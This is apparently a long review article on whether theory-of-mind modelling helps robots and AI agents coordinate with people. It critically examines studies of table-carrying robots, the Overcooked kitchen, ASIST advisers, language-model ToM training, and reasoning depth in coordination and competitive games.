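This is a good comparison because the two versions were otherwise the same, but five people are too few to show much. Three robots can be tried in six orders, so five people can't cover them all, and practice could explain some of the difference.

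It is also unclear how much the module could have contributed, because it ran only once every two steps and so updated its estimate just twice per task. If the second update came after the fourth step, it could affect little more than the last move. The probability of the correct picture rose with each update, but the robot had only four pictures to choose from, always including the correct one.

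The third version of the robot used a policy trained by self-play. It averaged 10.2 steps, and trust fell to 57.1. Only one of the five people finished the task with it, and the other four gave up in frustration after 8 to 14 steps. In simulation, two self-play policies completed the same building task in all ten runs, averaging five steps. These results don't show that ToM is better than learned coordination in general, because self-play also did badly with people in Overcooked, where training with varied partners worked much better.

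Other simulations suggest that the people did much of the coordinating. When two language-model planners worked together, they finished in 60% of the runs and took 12 steps on average. When one partner was a person, the pair always finished and needed about half as many steps. Participants could also talk to the robot and suggest where to put a piece, which may have made up for much of what it failed to infer.

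### Working out whether someone will give way

Some robots infer only one fact about their partner. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studied a robot that carries a table through a door with a person. Facing the door works better for the robot because it gives its sensor a clear view. The person doesn't know this and may prefer to turn the table the other way. If they try to turn it in different directions, the table doesn't move.

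The robot estimates the person's adaptability, $\alpha$, which is the probability that she will switch to the robot's way after seeing what it is doing. If she keeps to her own way, the robot updates its estimate:

$$P(\alpha \mid \text{she doesn't switch}) \propto (1-\alpha)\,P(\alpha)$$

Suppose the robot initially considers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely. It then estimates a 50% chance that she will switch. This falls to 25% after she refuses once and to about 17% after she refuses again. The robot weighs this chance against the benefit of its preferred route, so it insists at first and gives in once it is confident that she won't switch.

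In an online experiment, 69 people who initially preferred the worse route clicked buttons to choose which way to turn the table, and watched a video when it moved. With the robot that estimated adaptability, 57% switched to the better route, compared with 26% with a robot that learned their preference by swapping roles with them. People also rated the robot that estimated adaptability as more trustworthy than one that never gave way, but they weren't significantly more satisfied with it.

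The study measured what people did, but the comparison favours the adaptive robot because it was designed to persuade people, while the other was designed to learn what they wanted. A better test would include a robot that insisted three times with everyone and then gave in. If that robot did equally well, estimating each person's adaptability would be unnecessary. The robot could also have told people about its sensor, and many might then have switched.

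An incorrect model of how people adapt can cause problems. In a pilot with 30 people, the robot assumed that they reacted only to the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching directions at the same time. When someone returned to their original direction, the robot mistakenly inferred that the person was adapting to it. Nikolaidis and colleagues then assumed that people reacted to the previous three steps, which described their behaviour better.

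In one of two follow-up experiments, 43 people carried the table repeatedly, but the results didn't support the prediction that less adaptable people would come to trust the robot more and then adapt to it. In the other, 58 people carried the table and also had to pass a robot in a hallway. Those who hadn't adapted with the table were less likely to adapt in the hallway, so an estimate of someone's adaptability from one task may be useful in another.

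### Keeping up with a change of goal

A person's goals can change much faster than her general willingness to adapt. In the tea example, the robot handled this by giving older evidence less weight. But some older actions remain relevant. If a cook chops vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew, she can still use the vegetables, so the robot should take them into account when it works out her new goal.

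Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a robot that detects when a person changes her mind about what to cook in a kitchen with up to 30 recipes. It keeps several lists of her past actions, each made up of actions that could all belong to one recipe. If her latest action doesn't fit any list, the robot concludes she has changed her mind. It then looks for earlier actions that fit with the new one, first discarding those useful for the fewest recipes.

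The robot also chooses its actions to learn more about her goal. It does jobs that many of the remaining recipes require, such as boiling water, which leaves her with the jobs that distinguish one recipe from another. This partly answers Jung's objection that robots try to understand people by observing them passively.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a physical robot. They report that it identified the new goal quickly after a change and reduced task time, compared with three other methods. Two of these treat the goal as fixed, so the third, which allows for changes, is the more informative comparison. All three estimate the person's goal, so the results show the value of tracking changes well, but not how a robot with no model of her goal would perform.

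The method also assumes that the person and the robot take turns, that nobody repeats an action, and that the robot has a complete list of the possible goals. These assumptions would fail if a cook tasted the soup twice or made up a new dish.

### Robots that share knowledge with each other

Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, found that "shared mental models" greatly improved team performance. The term comes from research on human teams and refers to knowledge about the task and the team that members hold in common. In this experiment only the robots shared that knowledge, so the improvement is not evidence about ToM.

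In a virtual-reality room, participants played astronauts on a spacecraft. Their main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover reported them. Meanwhile, fuel tubes in three parts of the spacecraft kept getting damaged, and participants had to switch off a damaged tube before one of two virtual robots could repair it. The robots could act on their own or follow spoken instructions.

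In one version, the two robots shared a knowledge base, so each always knew where the other was and which tubes it had repaired. In the other version, each robot had its own knowledge base and learned about its partner only if the participant passed on the information. Participants rarely did this, so the robots often ended up in the same part of the spacecraft and left the other parts unattended.

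Each team's score was the time it kept going multiplied by its accuracy on the map. Teams whose robots shared knowledge scored 9.51 on average, compared with 5.60 for the other teams, and repaired 54% of the damaged tubes, compared with 35%. People working with the robots that shared knowledge didn't report a lower workload, perhaps because they used the time they saved to do more.

Gervits and colleagues state in a footnote that the robots' model didn't include the human's knowledge or goals. The improvement therefore came from the robots having more information about each other and the tubes. Connecting two robots' databases may be an easier way to improve some teams than modelling the person they work with.

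The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Gervits and colleagues recruited 36 people but analysed only 26. They excluded two for technical problems and eight because their team had lasted little longer than the minimum time or they had scored zero on the map. Excluding people because they did badly can bias a comparison, especially if more of them came from one group than another.

### How the designs compare

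Of the studies in the table below, the one by Mangalindan and colleagues comes closest to combining a physical robot, a clean ablation and an objective outcome, but it had only five participants.

| Study | Robot | Did it remove only the partner model? | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2017 | Virtual | No, it compared different strategies | Objective (route chosen) and subjective |
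| Gervits and colleagues, 2020 | Virtual | No, the robots had no model of the person | Objective and subjective |
| Shvo and colleagues, 2022 | Physical | It compared robots with and without ToM | Subjective |
| Hellou and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated and physical | No | Accuracy of the model only |
| Andriella and colleagues, 2024 | Physical | No, the hints and explanations also differed | Objective and subjective |
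| Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025 | Virtual | Partly, the scripted remarks also differed | Subjective |
| Hellou and colleagues, 2025 | Physical | Partly, one version didn't correct people | Objective (corrections accepted) and subjective |
| Ghose and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated and physical | No, it compared ways of predicting goals | Objective |
| Mangalindan and colleagues, 2026 | Physical | Yes | Objective and subjective |

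## What experiments with software partners have found

Software agents have no cameras or arms to fail, and researchers can switch off one part of the program without changing the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, where 68 people played a game that scores each team with an agent whose theory-of-mind (ToM) module could be removed.

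### A shared kitchen with and without the module

The game was a version of Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues had earlier used to test learned partners. A person and an agent each control a chef in a ring-shaped kitchen with aisles so narrow that the chefs can block each other. They fill orders for three kinds of burger, made from bread, beef and lettuce. They earn 15 to 25 points for a burger and lose 10 for a wrong dish or a missed order. If they leave beef in the pan too long, it catches fire, and they can't use the pan until they put out the fire and remove the burnt beef.

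As in Carroll and colleagues' version, both players can see the whole kitchen but not what the other intends. The burgers share ingredients, so if Ana picks up bread, her partner can't tell which burger she is making, and they may both start on the same one.

The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. The model was too slow to choose every move, so prewritten rules handled most of the play and the model adjusted them every 25 steps of a 500-step game. Every 75 steps, the ToM module read the history of the game and wrote notes for the rest of the agent to use, covering the human's habits, her probable plan and how the agent should adapt to her.

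In the version without ToM, the module didn't run. This is a clean ablation, but both versions could still read the record of the human's actions, so the version without the module might have inferred her plan from that.

When the module is on, the team has mutual theory of mind, meaning the human and the agent each model the other. If Ana thinks the agent will cook the beef, she chops lettuce instead. The agent sees her chopping and concludes that she is leaving the beef to it. Each partner's guess changes the behaviour that the other is trying to interpret. With the module off, Zhang and colleagues treat the process as one-way, since only the human models the other. Earlier studies of mutual theory of mind mostly relied on language, such as students' messages to a virtual teaching assistant, whereas players in the kitchen can also learn from each other's actions.

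Zhang and colleagues split the participants into four groups, in which both the human and the agent could send messages, only the human could, only the agent could, or neither could. The human clicked buttons for ready-made messages such as "We need beef", and the agent wrote its own short sentences. Everyone played three games with each version of the agent and knew the two versions only by colour. Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people but excluded 12 because their data were incomplete or they had hardly taken part.

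The table shows the average of each person's best score out of three games.

| Who could send messages | People | Score without ToM | Score with ToM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.75 | 165.00 | +1.25 |
| Only the human | 17 | 175.59 | 168.53 | −7.06 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.53 | 169.71 | +1.18 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.22 | 180.83 | +3.61 |

Across all 68 people, the version with theory of mind scored 0.2 points lower on average than the version without it. None of the differences between the two versions is statistically significant, and the largest is less than half the points awarded for the lowest-scoring burger.

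A null result can also come from a study that is too small. The reported standard deviations imply a margin of error of at most about 8.5 points on the overall difference, assuming that people who did well with one version didn't tend to do badly with the other. A true gain of 20 points is therefore very unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a gain of five points.

Zhang and colleagues used each person's best game to limit the effect of unusually bad games while people were still learning. This may also have hidden a benefit. If knowing a partner's plan mainly prevents serious mistakes, such as both players forgetting the same pan, most of the benefit would be in the bad games that this measure leaves out.

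Zhang and colleagues write that the agent's ToM reduced failures of cooperation (missed orders, wrong dishes and fires). Their reported results don't support this, because they include no comparison of failures with and without the ToM module. The only difference in failures the paper reports is that teams in which both sides could send messages averaged 0.77 more failures than teams in which only the human could.

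The module raised the agent's share of the key steps in making burgers, such as cooking the beef and serving, by two percentage points. People also agreed more strongly that the agent understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation ($d = 0.336$), which researchers usually call a small effect.

Zhang and colleagues say that this result held in every group, but their questionnaire results show the opposite for the group in which only the human could send messages. That group rated the agent 3.59 with ToM and 4.00 without it on a five-point scale. Those figures make the average gain across all participants less than a tenth of a point, which is too small to fit the reported effect. Swapping the two numbers would make the average gain about 0.28, which fits much better, so this may just be a misprint.

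Zhang and colleagues also report, based on people's written comments, that the module made the game seem easier in the two groups where the human could send messages. But people in those groups rated it harder to score high with the module than without it.

Teams scored lowest when both sides could send messages and highest when neither could. To send a message, people had to click a button with the mouse while steering their chef with the keyboard, and most sent fewer than one per game. Many also found it hard to read the agent's messages while playing. The result might be different if people could speak to the agent, so it doesn't show that talking is bad for teamwork in general.

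### A possible gain with a program

Before the experiment with people, Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with a rule-based program as the partner. Over ten games each, the version with ToM averaged 136 points and the version without it averaged 115.5. They write that the module "significantly enhances performance" but report no statistical test. The standard deviations were 25.77 and 30.04, so the test is easy to do:

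$$t = \frac{136 - 115.5}{\sqrt{25.77^2/10 + 30.04^2/10}} \approx \frac{20.5}{12.5} \approx 1.6$$

With so few games, $t$ would have to be at least about 2.1 to be significant at the 5% level. If the module made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 47.

So the module may not have helped with either kind of partner. If the gain with the program was real, it may have disappeared with people because people adapt. A partner that follows fixed rules leaves most of the adjusting to the agent, but Ana can adjust too. When she sees the agent pick up beef, she gets the lettuce, so it matters less whether the agent has worked out her plan. Many participants said they watched the agent and changed their own behaviour to suit it. This fits Jung's view that coordination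 comes mainly from mutual adjustment.

To help test this explanation, researchers could use the game recordings to count how often people dropped a task because the agent had already started it. If people did so more often when the module was off, they were probably making up for its absence.

The result may also have more mundane explanations. GPT-4o mini was a weak model, and participants noticed that the agent didn't always serve the most urgent order first and sometimes said one thing and did another. The module also updated its notes only about six times per game, so if a player changed plans just after an update, the notes could be out of date for the next 75 steps.

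### Language models that do better on theory-of-mind tests

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, started from methods that are supposed to improve a language model's ToM, and tested whether they also make the model more useful in conversation. They tried four:

- A prompt tells the model to anticipate what the user needs and what she will ask next.
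- A prompt tells the model to work out what the user knows and wants before it answers.
- The model trains on example answers to questions about ToM stories.
- The model trains on such questions by reinforcement learning.

Gong and colleagues applied these methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, but used reinforcement learning only on Llama. They then tested the models on goal-oriented tasks, which have a measurable result, and on supportive conversations, where the user's experience matters most.

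The goal-oriented tasks were writing code, editing documents and answering questions on subjects such as maths and physics. No method produced a significant improvement on any of them. On the questions, the original GPT-4o scored 83.2%, and the modified versions scored between 82.6% and 83.4%. The original Llama scored 71.4%, and all four modified versions scored slightly lower. Training Llama on example answers significantly reduced its physics score, from 74.8% to 68.2%.

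The users in these tests were simulated. Gong and colleagues argue that the simulations are well established and agree with results from real users, so a study with people would have added little. But a simulation can reproduce the average score and still leave out the situations where a partner model would help, such as when a real user misunderstands the first answer and doesn't mention it. Many of the questions also left little to infer about what the user wanted, since someone who asks for the solution to a maths problem usually just wants the solution.

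The methods did better on supportive conversations. On one set of counselling conversations, both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58. Llama's results were mixed, and reinforcement learning lowered its ethics rating by up to 0.40 points.

Real people showed almost no shared preference among the versions. Gong and colleagues recruited 100 people, who each talked for three rounds about a topic that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or pressure at university. In each round, they ranked anonymous replies from different versions of one model. There were four versions of GPT-4o, so random ranking would give each an average rank of 2.5. The actual averages ranged from 2.43 to 2.56. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement between participants was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. Neither is significantly different from zero.

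After each round, the conversation continued from the reply the participant had ranked first. Participants could therefore switch between versions from round to round, so the ranking could have missed a benefit that builds up when one version learns about the user over a whole conversation.

The methods also varied widely in how much they improved the models' scores on ToM tests. On one set of stories about nested beliefs, GPT-4o's score rose from 49% to at most 52%. On another set, the prompt about the user's knowledge and wishes slightly lowered both models' scores, while reinforcement learning raised Llama's from 61% to 81%. Yet that version of Llama did no better overall on the goal-oriented questions, and participants gave it about the same average rank as the original. It had trained on similar stories, so it may have improved on those without getting better at understanding users.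 The study is good evidence that these four methods do little for users, but it can't show whether a much better model of the user would help.

### AI advisers to human teams

An AI system can also help people coordinate with each other. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme, in which AI advisers watched human teams and sent them messages. The programme's researchers collected data from 1,160 games of Minecraft, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024).

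*TRIBE* (2026) describes the programme's third study. Teams of an engineer, a medic and a transporter carried out two 17-minute search-and-rescue missions, and their score depended on how many victims they rescued. Some teams had one of six AI advisers, while others had a human adviser or none. According to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), each AI adviser was meant to model what the team members were thinking and use this model to choose messages that would influence how the team worked and "potentially" how well the mission went.

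In *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the AI advisers' messages by content. About 14% explicitly mentioned a player's state of mind or intentions. In one, an adviser told a player that "it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim". In another, an adviser told a player that the medic appeared to be treating victims regardless of how badly hurt they were.

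In the second mission, teams that received more of these messages scored lower ($r = -0.286$) and rescued fewer critical victims ($r = -0.242$). Williams and colleagues suggest that the messages may have interfered with the players' own thinking about their teammates, or repeated information they already had.

However, poor performance could have prompted the messages. If an adviser sends "it seems you need some help" whenever a rescue takes too long, weak teams will get more of these messages than strong ones, even if every message helps. The advisers also differed in the number and kinds of messages they sent, so some of the correlation may come from other differences between them. When Williams and colleagues looked at the share of a team's messages that mentioned states of mind, instead of the number, they found almost no correlation with the score ($r = -0.076$).

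An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by having the adviser write its messages as usual but delivering only a random half of them. If teams did worse just after receiving a message about someone's state of mind than just after such a message was withheld, the messages themselves would be the cause.

Williams and colleagues also measured only what the advisers said about people's minds, but an adviser can use ToM without mentioning it. For example, an adviser might work out that the medic doesn't know about a victim in the next room, and tell her about the victim. The message is about the victim, although the adviser chose it by modelling what the medic knew.

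*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports that advisers' messages helped when they gave objective information to the right person at the right time, while messages that only tried to motivate the team made performance worse. One of the main uses of a partner model is to work out who needs a fact and when. But a fixed rule, such as telling the medic about every critical victim that anyone finds, might do nearly as well.

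The study included teams with no adviser, so researchers can check whether the advisers raised team scores, but Williams and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Even a clear improvement couldn't be attributed to ToM specifically, because the study didn't test the same advisers without ToM.

### Answering questions about minds and acting on the answers

A model can correctly infer what its partner believes and still coordinate poorly, because it must also decide what to do about that belief and then do it successfully. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tests these three steps separately for six model set-ups, using household and scheduling tasks in which some information isn't available to everyone.

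Some tests give the model the relevant evidence, and others give it the beliefs themselves. If a model plans well once it has the beliefs, it had trouble inferring them, but if it still plans badly, it has trouble using them. Across the six set-ups, models could do well on one of the three steps and badly on another. A model could score high for inferring beliefs and still fail the task, or score low and succeed. Each model tried each task only once, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

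Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures in EnactToM, the simulated house in which language models control several agents, and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one case, an agent knew which cabinet an object had to go on, but told its partners only after they had put it on the wrong one. In another, an agent opened a fridge as required but didn't tell the teammates who needed to know. A third agent kept asking its partner to do something in a room that the partner couldn't enter. Juneja and colleagues had already removed tasks that the agents couldn't complete when they had all the information, so trouble with doors and objects probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

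None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts. This headline result adds little to the gap already seen in single attempts, where the models succeeded only about 5% of the time. If attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, a model would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 8,000, so a score of zero is unsurprising.

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested an assistant called Tomcat on unclear instructions. Tomcat and a simulated human are in a grid of locked doors, and the human wants to reach a gem. If she walks up to a red door and says "Can you get the red key?", but a yellow door also stands between her and the gem, a good assistant brings both keys.

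Saad and colleagues used 20 such situations and gave Tomcat either two detailed sample problems or seven worked examples with some extra rules. They also had 52 students do the assistant's job. Three of the results show how inferring a goal relates to acting on it:

| Who did the assistant's job | Identified the goal | Chose the best actions | Planned the right sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sample problems | 50% | 55% | 25% |
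| GPT-4o, worked examples | 85% | 92.5% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, sample problems | 60% | 73.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, worked examples | 80% | 73.5% | 70% |
| Students | 80% | 86% | 71% |

With the worked examples, DeepSeek-R1 identified the human's goal more often but didn't choose better actions. GPT-4o improved on both. The students also identified the goal more often than they got the full sequence right, so some gap between understanding a goal and planning for it is normal for people too.

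GPT-4o identified the goal in about one more of the 20 situations than the students did, so the two are best treated as equal. The students never worked with Tomcat. The study shows that a language model can interpret unclear requests about as well as people can, but it doesn't show that people get more done with its help.

Verma and colleagues found a simpler failure when they used GPT-4 as a proxy for a person watching a robot. In 20 plain situations, its judgements of the robot's behaviour were similar to those of 100 people. The researchers then added a sentence to each situation stating that the person could not see the robot, which made "Can't say" the correct answer. GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 situations.

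Twenty people also watched a video of one of the situations with the robot blurred out, and 15 correctly chose "Can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images reported that it couldn't see the robot, but didn't apply this to the question about the observer and got it wrong.

### How far the results apply to current models

The language models in these experiments are much less capable than those available in December 2026. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and Gong and colleagues still used GPT-4o in their 2026 study with people. Current models may no longer make mistakes like the one Verma and colleagues found, and they are probably better at acting usefully on what they infer about a partner.

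That wouldn't necessarily make a separate ToM module more valuable. A stronger model may be able to work out a partner's plan directly from the history of the game. Removing the module would then make less difference than it did for GPT-4o mini. The module would be more likely to matter when the history is too long to reread at every step, or when the model has to track what several people have seen.

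No study seems to have tested this by having people work with a current model both with and without a partner model. New methods are often evaluated without people. *ToM2Vec* (2026), for instance, reports results from a six-party negotiation, the code-guessing game Decrypto, and Overcooked, where scores were averaged over 30 random seeds. Such tests can show that a method works with other programs, but Zhang and colleagues' pre-test is a reason not to assume that it will also help people.

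## Does deeper reasoning about the partner help?

In Zhang and colleagues' burger kitchen, the agent tried to predict a human who was also trying to predict the agent. To get her next move right, the agent might have to work out what she expected it to do. Tavella and colleagues, who propose higher-order machine theory of mind (ToM), assume that this deeper reasoning helps. Other researchers think coordination depends on whether the two partners' depths of reasoning are compatible.

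### Why equal depths can clash

The usual formal definition of reasoning depth comes from economics. An agent of depth 0 doesn't consider how its partner reasons. An agent of depth 1 assumes that its partner has depth 0, works out what such a partner would do, and chooses the best response. In general, an agent of depth $k$ best-responds to a partner it assumes to have depth $k-1$:

$$a_k = \arg\max_a Q(s, \hat{a}_{k-1}, a)$$

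Here $s$ is the situation, $\hat{a}_{k-1}$ is the action a partner of depth $k-1$ would take in it, and $Q$ is the value to the team of the two actions together.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, gave language-model agents fixed theory-of-mind depths of 0, 1 or 2 and had them play a simple game. Two players choose A or B at the same time, without talking. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. In the basic version, the players remember only the previous round, and the game starts just after a round in which their choices matched.

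Suppose both have just chosen A.

- A depth-0 agent expects its partner to choose A again, so it switches to B.
- A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays at A.
- A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay at A, so it switches to B.

When a depth-0 agent plays with a depth-1 agent, the depth-0 agent switches to B and the depth-1 agent stays at A. They score immediately, and neither has a reason to change. A depth-1 agent and a depth-2 agent coordinate in the same way. But two depth-0 agents both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and keep alternating. Two depth-1 agents stay at A for the whole game, each waiting for the other to move.

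Depths 0 and 2 also clash, because the second step of reasoning brings the agent back to the choice it would have made with no model of its partner. By the same logic, a depth-3 agent would stay at A and do well with a depth-0 partner, although Mu and colleagues didn't test depths above 2. So in this game, success depends only on whether one depth is odd and the other even.

The table shows average results over 30 runs. The two-choice game lasted 15 rounds, so the highest possible score was 75. Mu and colleagues also used a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, where a failed run counted as 100 steps. Where the table gives two numbers, the agents swapped roles.

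| Depths | Points, one-round memory | Points, longer memory | Steps in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 49 and 51 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16 and 22 | 95 and 99 |

These huge differences support the claim that a mismatch in depth can ruin coordination, but they don't show that deeper reasoning helps. The pairs with depths 1 and 2 did no better in the two-choice game than the pairs with depths 0 and 1, and were slightly slower in Overcooked.

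### An agent that estimates its partner's depth

An agent that doesn't know its partner's depth can try to learn it. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent imagines three partners, with depths 0, 1 and 2, and predicts what each would do. After every move, it checks which predictions were right. One version follows whichever imagined partner has made the fewest mistakes. Another version, which uses an algorithm called Hedge, picks one at random, with a probability that falls after each mistake:

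$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\, e^{-\ell_k}$$

The loss $\ell_k$ is 1 if the prediction for depth $k$ was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose the real partner switches after the first clash. The depth-1 prediction was wrong, so its weight falls from 1 to 0.37, while the other two stay at 1. The agent then follows depth 0 or depth 2 about 84% of the time.

Both versions worked well with partners of fixed depth, scoring between 70 and 75 in the two-choice game. But the version that follows the best record so far scored 0 when it played with a copy of itself. At first both copies assume that the other has depth 0 and will switch, so both stay. Each then concludes that the other has depth 1 and will stay again, so both switch. Because they have the same evidence, they always draw the same conclusions. The Hedge version scored 68 with a copy of itself because the two copies' random choices eventually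 differ.

An agent would do about as well with a much simpler rule, flipping a coin after every clash and otherwise repeating its last choice. Each flip has an even chance of ending the clash, so the agent loses one round on average and scores about 70. This holds whether its partner has depth 0, 1 or 2 or uses the same rule. In the two-choice game, estimating the partner's depth therefore gains at most 5 points out of 75 over a rule that doesn't model the partner.

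Overcooked is harder, and choosing at random wouldn't be enough there. Mu and colleagues paired several types of agent with different partners. The two that adapted their depth of reasoning took 48 and 49 steps on average, while those with a fixed depth took between 56 and 65. But an agent that had learned by practising with a population of other agents, and had no explicit model of its partner's depth, also took 49.

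Mu and colleagues also looked for conditions where matching depths matters less. They added a third choice, C, and made the agents' choices more random. Players still scored by choosing differently, but two of the three options now differed from whatever the partner chose, so a wrong prediction often did no harm. With one-round memory, mismatched pairs scored between 41 and 66. One supposedly well-matched pair, with depths 1 and 2, scored only 47, slightly below the 50 that two players choosing at random would average.

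They conclude that matching matters most when the best action is clear and the agents are rational. They changed both conditions at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. No people took part in any of these tests. People are often inconsistent, and most household jobs have more than one acceptable division of labour, so matching depths may matter less with people than the 75-to-0 result suggests.

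### Depth helps more in competition

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had reported a similar result twelve years earlier in *Theory of Mind*, which simulated agents that learned about each other over hundreds of rounds. In a game that rewarded coordination, two agents of depth 0 failed, as did two of depth 1, while agents of different depths did much better. Two agents of depth 2 also did well. They had to estimate each other's depth, and usually one treated its partner as depth 0 while the other treated its partner as depth 1, which in effect made their depths complementary. Going beyond depth 2 did not help further.

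In a competitive game of hide-and-seek, the agent that reasoned more deeply about its opponent consistently beat the shallower one. Competing players have a reason to think one step further than each other, because an opponent gains by being hard to predict. There is less need for this in cooperation, since a partner usually gains by being easy to predict and can stay simple while the other adapts.

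Even in competition, the benefit soon levels off. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated a bidding game and three versions of rock-paper-scissors. Agents with first- and second-order ToM clearly beat opponents with less, but third-order ToM added little. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) found a similar pattern in a trading game where the players' interests partly conflicted. First-order agents offered better trades and second-order agents did better still, but returns diminished after that.

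The group's best case for second-order ToM in cooperation comes from a game in which the players have to invent a way to communicate. In de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij's *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, a sender and a receiver each have a token in the centre of a three-by-three grid. Each token must end up on its own goal tile, but only the sender knows where the goals are. The sender moves first and can communicate only through the path it takes.

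Suppose the tiles are numbered from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right, and the sender must finish on tile 1 and the receiver on tile 3. Both know that senders prefer short paths that pass through the receiver's goal. If the sender goes right, up, left and left, it passes through tiles 6, 3 and 2 before reaching tile 1. The receiver can rule out tile 2, since the sender could have taken a shorter path through it, but can't tell whether its goal is 3 or 6. If the sender goes up, right, left and left instead, it never touches tile 6, so the receiver can identify tile 3. A second-order sender chooses this path because it works out how the receiver will interpret it.

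De Weerd and colleagues counted how many rounds failed before each pair could communicate all 56 combinations of goals.

| Depths of sender and receiver | Senders prefer any short path | Senders prefer a short path through the receiver's goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 771 | 776 |
| 0 and 1 | 49 | 7 |
| 1 and 1 | 139 | 85 |
| 1 and 2 | 108 | 13 |
| 2 and 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 144 | 0 |

When senders preferred any short path, a zero-order sender and a first-order receiver performed best, and deeper reasoning by either agent worsened performance. A second-order sender made no mistakes with a first- or second-order receiver when senders preferred paths through the receiver's goal. Second-order reasoning therefore helped because the agents already shared a preference about how to send messages, which the sender could use to avoid ambiguity.

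The benefit is real, but it depends on the sender knowing how the receiver interprets paths. In these simulations the sender always knew, because each agent predicted its partner by imagining itself in the partner's place, and both had the same preferences. A machine can't assume that a person shares its preferences. De Weerd and colleagues also report that pairs of people solved over 95% of comparable rounds in an earlier experiment, typically by moving to the receiver's goal, pausing there, then going on to the sender's. A robot that knew this convention could simply pause at the receiver's goal.

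### How deeply people reason

If a machine has to fit its partner's depth, the next thing to find out is how deep people go. In one common experiment, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If people choose at random, the average is about 50, so a depth-1 player picks 33, a depth-2 player picks 22, and so on. The implied depth $d$ of a group with average choice $m$ is given by

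$$m = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^d$$

*K-Level Reasoning* (2024) collects results from earlier experiments with people. Groups in the laboratory chose 35 on average, which implies a reasoning depth of 0.87. Newspaper readers reached 1.91 and game theorists 2.63. These are group averages, so a depth of 0.87 could come from a mix of people who guess and people who think two steps ahead.

Another game is meant to separate these types. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, a depth-1 player asks for 19 and a depth-2 player for 18. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), the game's designers found that a mix of depths from 0 to 3, plus some people choosing at random, best explained the results. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated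 games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) classified a substantial fraction of people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as level 1 or 2, and found that cognitive ability and experience predicted higher levels.

People can reason more deeply about other people's minds than they usually do. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge (2019), in *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, cite studies in which adults answered fourth-order questions about stories much better than chance. The researchers tested whether people would also reason deeply in a competition called the Mod game. Two players each choose a number from 1 to 24, arranged in a circle so that 1 follows 24, and a player scores by choosing the number one above the opponent's. Sixteen students played against software agents and knew how deeply each agent reasoned, except for one agent that changed its depth at random every round.

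The students won a median of 16 rounds out of 20 against the depth-1 agent, 5 against depth 2 and 3 against depth 3. Against the agent that kept changing, they won only 1, about what they would get by guessing. They also took longer to choose against deeper opponents, averaging 3.7 seconds against depth 1 and 6.7 against depth 3. A statistical comparison of strategies suggested that students adjusted to their opponent. Against the depth-3 agent, the most common strategies were third-order (23% of students) and fourth-order (21%).

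But a player can win some of these games without thinking about the opponent's mind. Suppose Ana has just won by playing 10 against the agent's 9. The depth-1 agent assumes she expects it to repeat 9, so it predicts she will play 10 again and plays 11. She wins by playing 12, two above her last number. If she keeps adding two, she wins every round. Adding two was the most common move against this agent for each of the sixteen students.

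Veltman and colleagues found that ToM strategies still described the students better than a fixed habit of adding a number, because the students' departures from that habit weren't random. But the researchers acknowledge that the circular layout may have encouraged people to think in steps around the circle, which could make their reasoning look deeper than it was. The fourth-order result is therefore weak evidence about how deeply people reason, though the results show that people can adjust when they know what kind of opponent they face.

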